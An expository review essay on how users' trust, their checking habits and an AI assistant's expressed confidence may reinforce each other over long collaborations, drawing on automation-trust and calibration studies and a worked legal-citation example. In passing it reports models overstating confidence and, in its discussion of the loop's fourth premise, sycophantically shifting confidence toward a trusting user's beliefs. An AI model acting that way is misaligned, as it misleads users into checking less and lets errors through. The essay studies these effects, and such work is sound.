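# Feedback Loops Between Human Trust and Model Confidence in Long Collaborations

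## What trust, scrutiny and expressed confidence are, and how they could form a loop

Many people now use an AI assistant for the same kind of work every day for weeks or months. Over that time, a user forms a view of how good the assistant is, which affects how carefully they check its output. That view is affected by how the answers are worded and by the mistakes the user happens to find. The user's messages also become input to the large language model that writes the answers, and they may change how confident the next answer sounds. These influences could form a loop in which the user's trust and the model's expressed confidence increase each other while the model's accuracy stays the same.

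Engineers met an earlier version of this problem in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at plants where designers had automated routine control and left a human to watch for trouble. Bainbridge argued that people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that operators will not monitor a system properly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installs the automatic system because it outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is working. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed the research on how people decide when to use such systems. They wanted reliance to match what a system can do, and gave examples of people relying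 too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers altogether. Lee and See described trust and reliance as a closed loop. Operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

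### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or acting on it. Scrutiny is the checking a user does before accepting the output, and it varies in frequency and thoroughness. Someone who opens every source an assistant cites but reads only the first line of each is checking often but not very thoroughly.

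Trust and reliance usually occur together, but not always. Lee and See describe trust without reliance in an operator who trusts an automatic controller and means to use it, but has no time to switch it on. The reverse could happen with a chatbot. A lawyer with a filing due at five o'clock might think the research tool is unreliable but paste in its paragraph anyway because there is no time to write another. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, found a more lasting version of this pattern. The students trusted their human teachers more than the AI, but readily relied on the AI because it was available at all hours and they could ask it questions without risking embarrassment.

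Trust and scrutiny can also vary independently. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found essentially no correlation between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how regularly they double-checked them (r = .01, 95% confidence interval from −.15 to +.17). About two-thirds said they double-check before acting. This makes sense if checking is a habit or a job requirement, as when an accountant trusts a colleague and audits the books regardless. But Pyae measured each attitude and habit with a single question, and most respondents were students. Removing five people who had ticked the same answer throughout moved the correlation to −.12, which is in the negative direction the loop would require but still statistically indistinguishable from zero. More importantly, the survey compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show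 whether any one of them checks less as their own trust grows.

Overreliance means accepting wrong output that the user should have rejected or checked. A missed error is a wrong output that the user accepts without noticing that it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance, too, is a behaviour, and lists saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance besides trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) concludes that researchers cannot tell from a trust questionnaire whether people will rely on a system, or from watching them rely on it whether they trust it.

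### Three meanings of confidence

Expressed confidence is how sure the model sounds to the user, in words ("this is settled law") or numbers ("80% sure"), whatever its actual chance of being right. Internal probability is the probability the model computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it generates text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to "B" measures how strongly it favours that answer. Ordinary users never see this number. Self-confidence is how sure the user is of their own judgment. When something in an answer looks odd, a user with little self-confidence may assume the mistake is their own.

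The confidence a model expresses often doesn't match its internal probability. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted linear predictors to the numbers inside three small open models. In one model, a single direction in the space of those numbers tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts (r = 0.80). A different direction, almost at right angles to the first, predicted the confidence the model stated. The network therefore held usable information about its own accuracy, but its stated confidence reflected little of it. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) likewise found no significant correlation between stated confidence and internal uncertainty. The two may match better in larger models, but this isn't guaranteed.

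The reader's interpretation of a hedge adds more noise. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of probability a hedged answer conveyed. English speakers gave ranges that were on average 23 percentage points wide, so a phrase like "it seems likely" gives a reader only a rough idea of the odds.

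A model's stated confidence can also change the user's self-confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes in 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's level and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct weakened the effect. In much office work, people get no such feedback or get it months late.

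### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant says it is 80% sure of each of ten answers. If eight are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If six are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident by the same amount. Ten answers are too few to judge by, since an assistant with an 80% chance of getting each question right would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time.

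An assistant can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check. Suppose two assistants each get eight out of ten answers right. One gives 80% confidence for every answer. The other gives 100% for five answers, all of them correct, and 60% for the other five, three of which are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second lets the user skip checking half the answers.

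Measured models fall short of both. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, which matters more than the average to anyone deciding what to check. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average when their real chance of being right was under 10%. It is hard to say how far newer models have improved. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

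Users do not correct for this on their own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the same answers were right. The people's estimates were much worse calibrated, and their errors on multiple-choice questions were mostly overestimates of the model's accuracy.

### The four premises

Engineers call feedback negative when it counteracts a change and positive when it amplifies one. A thermostat provides negative feedback by turning on the heating when the room cools, which warms it up again. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker provides positive feedback, which produces a howl. Positive feedback is not necessarily good, and it can amplify a decrease as well as an increase. For example, Lee and See point out that an operator who distrusts a system will not use it, and so never sees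 the performance that might have changed their mind.

Work with an assistant contains some of each. A caught error is negative feedback, because it should lower trust and make the user check more. The loop hypothesis is that positive feedback can overpower this correction, and it rests on four premises:

1. Confident wording raises the user's trust.
2. Trust lowers the user's scrutiny.
3. Missed errors leave trust intact or raise it.
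4. The user's trust raises the model's expressed confidence.

If any of these links fails, the full loop breaks, though part of it may survive. Trust and scrutiny could still affect each other through missed errors even if the model's wording never changed, which is the smaller loop Lee and See described. Whether either loop keeps growing or levels off depends on how strong each link is, and working that out takes equations.

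The link from the user's trust to the model's confidence is the new part of the loop. Lee and See noted that trust between people is symmetrical, in that each party is aware of the other's trust and responds to it, but that trust between people and machines is not. An autopilot behaves the same way whether or not the pilot trusts it. A language model takes the user's words as input, but it has no access to the trust itself, so trust can only affect the model's confidence by changing what the user writes. For example, a trusting user might express less doubt or repeat an earlier answer as fact. There is some reason to expect an effect, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that training on human ratings can make models more sycophantic, which includes shifting their confidence to fit the user's beliefs.

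*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulated a complete loop. The model's confidence raised a simulated user's trust. As both rose, the model received more repetitions of its own claims, with no new evidence. The simulated user follows a formula, so the study tests how models respond to a trusting user but doesn't show whether real users behave that way.

### Once round the loop

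In this invented example, a legal researcher asks an assistant for precedents every working day. She uses ten citations a day, and one in twenty is wrong, because either the case does not exist or the court held something else. In the first weeks she opens every case in a database and reads the relevant passage, so she finds all five errors in every hundred citations.

The assistant's answers are well written. They describe a case as "the leading authority", cite the exact paragraph, and are usually right. Her trust rises, partly because of the assistant's record and partly because of its tone. By the third month she opens only one in five of the cases it cites. She now finds one of the five errors in every hundred citations, and the other four go into memos. A partner skims the memo, the dispute settles, and nobody on the other side looks the case up. If she counts every citation that caused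 no trouble as correct, the assistant's error rate seems to have dropped from 5% to 1%, although its accuracy has not changed. If she counted only the cases she opened, the rate would still be 5%. Psychologists use the term "learned carelessness" for the growing tendency to check less because earlier lapses had no visible consequences.

Her messages change as well. Early on, she used to ask whether any authority supported a point and add that she doubted it. Now she asks for a draft argument based on the rule in last week's case, which is one of the four. The model's input therefore contains the false rule as an established fact. If the last premise holds, the draft will state the rule more confidently than the original answer did, and she will read it with her trust already high.

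Courts regularly receive filings with errors that nobody caught. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney whose briefs cited cases that did not exist, one of several such episodes described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In June a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute in which both sides had filed invented citations. Aycock blamed a "practice of blindly relying on technology", according to the law firm Steptoe. These cases are good evidence that scrutiny fails but little evidence for the loop, which would require that the lawyers once checked properly and then gradually stopped.

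### When checking less makes sense

Even a gradual fall in checking would not prove harm, because checking costs time. Suppose it takes the researcher 15 minutes to open and read a case, a wrong citation that slips through costs 20 hours of repair, and a check always finds the error. A check is worth making when

error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of the check.

At an error rate of 5%, each check saves 60 minutes on average and takes 15, so she should check everything. At 0.5%, a check saves only 6 minutes on average, and she would do better to spend the 15 minutes on something else. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%.

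One explanation Lee and See offer for poor monitoring is a cycle in which greater trust leads to less vigilance, which leads to greater trust. Another, which they take from Moray, is that operators monitor in a "eutactic" way, weighing the attention that checking takes against the probability of a failure. On that account, someone who watches a reliable system less is monitoring well, even though they will occasionally miss a failure. The experiments they review are consistent with both explanations. People whose only task was monitoring detected almost all failures, while people with several other tasks did worse, which could be because they trusted the system too much or because they had better uses for their attention.

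The difference lies in the error rate the user assumes. Optimal monitoring requires an estimate close to the true rate, but the researcher assumes 1%. At that rate, a check takes 15 minutes and saves 12 on average, so she is right to skip it by her own estimate. At the true rate of 5%, she loses a net 45 minutes on average each time she skips a check. Her skipping checks would be drift, meaning a lasting change in trust, reliance or scrutiny that the system's actual accuracy does not justify. A researcher whose assistant really had improved to a 0.5% error rate would look the same from the outside. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of the assistant's accuracy that does not depend on what the researcher or the assistant noticed.

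## Whether confident wording makes people accept more

To test whether confident wording raises trust, researchers show people advice expressed with different levels of confidence and count how often they take it. This measures reliance on single answers rather than trust in the system, which only some of the experiments also ask about. Expressed confidence clearly affects how often people accept advice, but researchers have found only a small effect on trust, or none.

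### Confidence labels on right and wrong advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI adviser. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, choosing from five options. They then saw the AI's answer, with a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could keep or change their own. The AI was right on only 10 of the 20 puzzles, but this was still better than people in a pilot study, who had solved about 26% unaided. On eight puzzles the label matched the AI's accuracy, with high confidence when it was right and slight confidence when it was wrong. On seven the label was misleading, with slight confidence when the AI was right and high confidence when it was wrong. On the remaining five the AI was moderately confident.

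The advice raised participants' accuracy over their first answers by 20 percentage points with good labels, but by only 2 with misleading ones. Fregosi and colleagues looked at two errors that could explain the difference. They measure automation bias as giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and conservatism bias as keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right. They express each as an odds ratio comparing the people who made the error with those in the same position who avoided it, so a value above 1 means more people made the error than avoided it.

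| Confidence label | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

People who had the right answer usually kept it, even when the AI gave highly confident wrong advice. But they switched about three times as often as when the wrong advice was only slightly confident. Stated confidence made an even bigger difference when the AI was right. Most people with a wrong answer switched if the AI was highly confident, but most refused to if it was only slightly confident. An assistant that hedges too much can therefore leave people with wrong answers too.

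A weakness of the design is that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If the wrong answers labeled high-confidence also happened to be more tempting, people would have accepted them more often regardless of the label. This might also explain why automation bias was lowest for the moderate label, when one would expect that of the low-confidence label.

### Confidence in ordinary sentences

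Chatbots seldom attach labels to their answers, so a more realistic test varies the wording of the answers themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues had 179 people estimate how likely a model's answer was to be correct. Each answer came with an explanation that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Different people saw the same question with different wording, which avoids the problem with the logic puzzles. For all three models in the study, people's estimates rose with each step up in expressed confidence. Some of this increase may have come from the content of the explanations, since the unsure ones often added reasons for doubt.

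People in the same experiments could do little with an accurate warning that the model was unsure. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. People's estimates of which answers were right improved, but their own answers didn't. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, so a hedge mainly helps people who can look up the answer.

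In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. They used 60 hard geography questions from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), and each participant saw 30 in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the beginning of a model's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. When the opening was emphatic, they chose to rely on the model about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

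Whether people accept an answer depends on how sure it sounds compared with what they are used to, so counting hedges can be misleading. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. This did not necessarily protect Japanese users, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, apparently because they read the hedge as ordinary politeness.

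Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often a user would rely on an emphatic answer that was wrong. They multiplied the share of a model's emphatic answers that were wrong by the share of emphatic openings that people relied on. The result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 25% and 55% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. This calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong emphatic answer as on a right one, which had to be true in this task because they never saw the answer. The figures are probably too high for users who know some geography, since they would catch some of the errors.

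The finding that may matter most for the loop is that people relied on plain openings like "The answer is..." even more than on emphatic ones. Language models also rarely express how certain they are unless someone asks. People therefore already rely on a typical chatbot answer about as much as wording can make them, and adding "definitely" might not increase that reliance. Acceptance would instead depend on whether the assistant hedges at all.

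### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied how people respond to AI advice that is nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got such questions wrong. One question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The model answered a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected Monica's practical and resourceful nature. The correct answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo.

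In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. The people with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have dropped an answer they would otherwise have got right. Only one experiment measured participants' confidence in their answers, and the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI.

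Three of the experiments tested whether people guessed because there was no penalty for being wrong. They included conditions that paid 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. Participants without access to AI declined 21% to 41% of the time. Those with access still declined only 2% to 8% of the time, although only 14% to 17% of their answers were correct.

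The money did lead people who could choose whether to consult the AI to ask for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another), and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no such interaction in any of the three experiments. In the last one, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, and the results were much the same.

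These large effects come from having access to advice. Everyone in the AI conditions could see similarly fluent answers, and no one got a hedged version, so the experiments can't separate the effect of confident wording from that of simply having an answer to write down. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open. People may have trusted the AI, having an answer available may have made committing to one seem easier, or the AI's fluency may have suppressed the feeling of not knowing. Only the first explanation matches the premise of the feedback loop. The experiments do show that a wrong answer can greatly raise a user's self-confidence, which may reduce checking independently of trust in the system.

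### Length, fluency and prior belief

Answers that sound sure often differ from hedged ones in other ways, and the best documented is length. Steyvers and colleagues varied length separately from confidence. Their long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and their shortest were single sentences of about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a standard measure of that ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentences.

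The effect of length can also be mistaken for the effect of another feature. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined whether a warm tone and references to the user's own situation made an assistant more persuasive. Neither had a significant effect by itself once the analysis accounted for length and readability. In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) have proposed experiments that vary confidence and elaboration separately, but they have not yet reported results.

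The cause of acceptance matters because the loop's last premise is about confidence. If people accepted more only because answers were longer, an assistant that became more confident with a trusting user would gain no extra acceptance unless its answers also got longer.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, offer good evidence that confident wording is only part of the reason people accept an AI's mistakes. In their task, a person tells an AI which puzzle piece to place but can't see the board, so the AI's message is the only clue to whether it picked the right one. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked what they would do next. With the AI's original messages, people would have accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the correct ones, so they could not tell them apart. When the messages also described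 the chosen piece precisely, people would have accepted 57% of the wrong placements, although the messages sounded just as confident. When the researchers then added a hedge to the messages for about half of the wrong placements, acceptance across all wrong placements, hedged or not, fell to 36%. Average message length differed by about one word between these last two conditions.

A single hedge probably reduced acceptance of wrong placements by more than the overall drop from 57% to 36%, because half of those placements had no hedge. If people still accepted the unhedged ones 57% of the time, they accepted the hedged ones only about 16% of the time.

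The researchers could match these hedges to the wrong placements only because they knew which ones were wrong. In another condition, they added hedges according to the model's own reported uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors. People then accepted 50% of the wrong placements, but their acceptance of correct ones fell from 79% to 60%. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which phrases like "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. So people react to the wording itself, whether or not it carries any information. The main caveat is that participants judged recordings and said what they would do, rather than working with the AI.

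Random assignment mostly answers another objection, that people who accept confident answers already believed in AI, because it spreads believers and sceptics evenly across the conditions. But prior beliefs still affect how much confident wording persuades people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, the surer people were of their own answer, the less likely an assistant was to change their minds.

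Greater confidence sometimes seems to make people accept less. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. An AI lie detector gave its verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and participants marked their own judgment on the same scale. The more confident the AI's verdict that someone was lying, the further participants' judgments were from it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone. Participants who rated their own lie detection above the AI's also departed from its verdict more.

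This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks. Loconte and colleagues measured the distance between the participant's mark on a scale and the AI's, and that distance can be larger when the AI's verdict is extreme. Someone who ignores the AI and always marks an account as slightly truthful will be further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one, without having reacted to the confidence. Still, people may well accept less from an AI that confidently says what they don't want to believe than the puzzle experiments would suggest. This limit probably matters less in most office work, where users want the assistant's answer to be right.

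### Users who notice the mismatch

Users might also learn that the confidence means little, which is a more serious problem for the premise. Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 252 people who judged whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Half of the participants received no help in judging that confidence. The other half were told in advance whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and saw the correct answers during ten training photos. Everyone then classified 30 more photos without feedback.

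Among the people without help, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Those with the overconfident AI switched to its answer in 70% of disagreements, compared with 57% for those with the well-matched AI. They also followed wrong advice more often, and working with the AI raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the other group.

Among the people with help, 74% recognised the overconfidence, and its effect reversed. They switched to the overconfident AI's answer 46% of the time, compared with 59% for the well-matched AI. The 10 points of extra confidence therefore lowered acceptance by about 13 points when people had reason to doubt it, about as much as it raised acceptance when they took it at face value. This didn't make them better at using the AI. They trusted its predictions less, although it was just as accurate, and rejected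 more of its correct advice. Their accuracy rose by 8 points, compared with 12.5 with the well-matched AI.

The experiment doesn't quite show that users will eventually notice when an assistant is overconfident, which would turn this link into negative feedback. Over ten training photos, an AI that is 70% accurate gets seven right, and one that deserves its 80% confidence gets eight. Nobody could reliably spot that difference unaided, so the explicit warning presumably accounts for most of the effect. Real users seldom get such a warning, but they see many more than ten answers, and some of the mistakes they find will be ones that the assistant stated with complete confidence.

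People also seem to disregard an answer's label once they find out whether the answer was right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question, with one of several indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. Poelitz and colleagues also cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether it was right, but that the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

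Expressed confidence should therefore matter most when people never find out whether an answer was right. This is bad for safety, because nothing else would correct people in those cases.

### From accepting answers to trusting the assistant

The loop's first premise is that users come to trust the model and carry that trust over to the next answer. The evidence that confidence affects trust is much weaker than the evidence that it affects acceptance of single answers. In the photo experiment by Li and colleagues, people without help switched to the overconfident AI's answer more often, but they rated their trust in its predictions at 5.2 on average, the same as for the well-matched AI. *Why not both?* (2023) found that high model confidence raised trust, but only by 3.7%, and the user's own confidence mattered slightly more. In the logic puzzle study, people rated highly confident advice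 0.6 points more useful than hesitant advice on a four-point scale, but they were rating each piece of advice and not the system as a whole.

Expressed confidence also shifted users' self-confidence in studies other than the income-prediction experiment, though by less than the film questions might suggest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty with showing none. Two of them lowered people's confidence in their own answers by up to 0.3 points out of five. The third, which marked uncertainty word by word, had no significant effect.

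People may treat confidence as information about a particular answer, which would explain how it can change what they accept without changing what they think of the system. It could still directly reduce how closely they check. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another said confidence would show "how much research I should put in myself". These users would check a confident answer less, whatever their general level of trust. A model of the feedback loop could therefore have expressed confidence directly affect how closely people check each answer, with at most a small separate effect on trust.

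It is unknown whether even that small effect accumulates. Most of these experiments showed people at most a few dozen answers in one sitting, and many let participants compare confident answers with hesitant ones. A user whose assistant sounds equally sure of everything has no such contrast, and may stop paying attention to its tone. The photo experiment offers some evidence that the effect doesn't require contrast, since each participant saw only one kind of AI and overconfidence still raised acceptance. But it covered only 40 photos, and a few weeks of daily work would involve hundreds of answers.

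Confident wording also can't produce drift by itself. The legal researcher's assistant called cases "the leading authority" in the first week as well as in the third month. That constant tone may help explain why she accepts a given citation, but not why she checks fewer citations than she used to. For her checking to decline, either the small effects on trust must add up over many sessions, or the assistant must begin to sound surer as she comes to trust it. Since people already rely on plain statements at least as much as on emphatic ones, the change to look for is that the assistant stops hedging where it once did.

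## Whether people who trust an assistant check it less

By the third month, the legal researcher opens only one in five of the cases her assistant cites. The loop's second premise is that growing trust causes declines like this one. But people also check less for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the assistant, so counting the cases she opened would not establish the cause. The evidence suggests that trust reduces checking in some situations, but that a person's general trust in an assistant poorly predicts how much they check it.

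### Four reasons to check less

If trust is the cause, the researcher checks less because she now expects fewer mistakes, so her checking should change when her expectations do. If the firm tells her it has switched to an untested model, we would expect her to go back to opening most of the cases, even though her screen looks the same and her deadlines haven't changed.

A user may check an assistant less through habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps repeating, even if her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed. If a box asks her forty times a day whether she has verified a citation, she may start clicking it away unread. Redesigning the box should then bring her attention back for a while, but news about the assistant's accuracy should have little effect. Her attention should also fall as she sees more boxes, whether or not the citations were correct. Wu, Wermke and colleagues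 (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time. They suggest that software developers review an AI agent's permission requests less closely as they accumulate during a session, but they have not tested this.

She would check less when she was busy with three other memos or tired late in the evening, and more after a night's sleep. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that operators monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not fix it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it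 demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more strongly, although the correlation was weak (ρ = .24).

She may also have decided that some checks aren't worth the time. To test this, one would make checks quicker or mistakes more serious without changing her trust, and see whether she checks more. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes more effort. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's answers, and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter said they decide whether to verify based on the likely consequences of a mistake. Most of those who didn't verify seemed to lack the knowledge to do so, which is a different problem from these four.

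Trusting an assistant and wanting to save effort are overlapping reasons to check it less, because a user who expects fewer errors also expects to gain less from checking. As with the legal researcher, the harm comes when the assistant makes more errors than the user expects.

### When checking less is complacency

Researchers often call people complacent when they monitor an automated system too little. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers should first compare a person's checking with an optimal rate, because a missed failure alone does not prove complacency.

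Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and always finds the error if there is one, and a missed error costs 60 minutes of repair. By the same rule as for the legal researcher, checking pays when

error rate × 60 > 2,

so the error rate must be above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. At an error rate of 2%, a hundred answers contain two errors on average. Checking all of them takes 200 minutes, while checking none leads to 120 minutes of repairs. The user who checks nothing misses every error and still comes out 80 minutes ahead. At an error rate of 5%, the same behaviour costs 300 minutes in repairs, and the user would have saved 100 minutes by checking everything.

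Some answers are riskier than others, so checking selectively is better than checking everything or nothing. Suppose 20 of the hundred answers are factual claims with an 8% error rate, and 80 are routine edits with a 0.5% error rate. The average is still 2%. Checking only the factual claims takes 40 minutes and leaves an average of 0.4 errors, which take up another 24 minutes, for a total of 64. A user who used to check all hundred answers and now checks only those 20 has rightly cut their checking by four-fifths.

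Someone who stops checking altogether won't find out if the error rate later rises above 1 in 30, so a few checks are worth making even below that rate. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose time is counted. If the check takes the user two minutes but the error would waste an hour of a client's time, a user who thinks only of their own time will never check.

Comparing behaviour with an optimum can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this with earlier data from a flight simulation in which participants did several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, which might look like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over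 time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. This conclusion depends on how the researchers set the penalties. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the two-minute example the error rate determines whether to check at all.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, while the other 14 diagnosed it themselves. Participants with the aid could verify its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers set an optimal standard for this checking by working out beforehand which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis and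 which were merely relevant.

Over three 40-minute blocks with the aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones, with no significant decline. They were mostly dropping checks they didn't need, so counting all the clicks would have given a false impression of growing complacency.

They did skip more of the necessary steps when a diagnosis was harder to verify. They completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The same people used the same aid for both kinds of fault, so this looks more like saving effort than trusting the aid more. It isn't clear that skipping steps was rational, because the experiment set no penalty for mistakes.

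### Looking at the data without taking it in

The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis in the last block with the aid, and 18 of the 42 participants accepted it. Of the 14 people working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The experimenters had told participants that the aid was not perfect and had warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

Of these 18 people, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so most of the group had not stopped checking. They spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while the people who caught the error slowed down. The two groups had spent the same time per reading in the earlier blocks, so their earlier timing didn't predict who would miss the failure. The people who caught the error may have slowed down because they noticed the contradiction, so the timing alone can't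 show that haste caused the others to miss it.

In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) asked participants what they had seen. Of 88 participants, 11 accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the data contradicted the aid and confirmed the diagnosis anyway, but could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering.

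These numbers are small, and in some earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the data. But the results are enough to show that counting checks overstates scrutiny. Judged by their clicks alone, those 11 operators would have seemed fully careful. A user who has begun to skim also has less reason to check, because each check finds fewer errors. If a two-minute check finds only half the errors, it is worth the time only when more than 1 answer in 15 is wrong.

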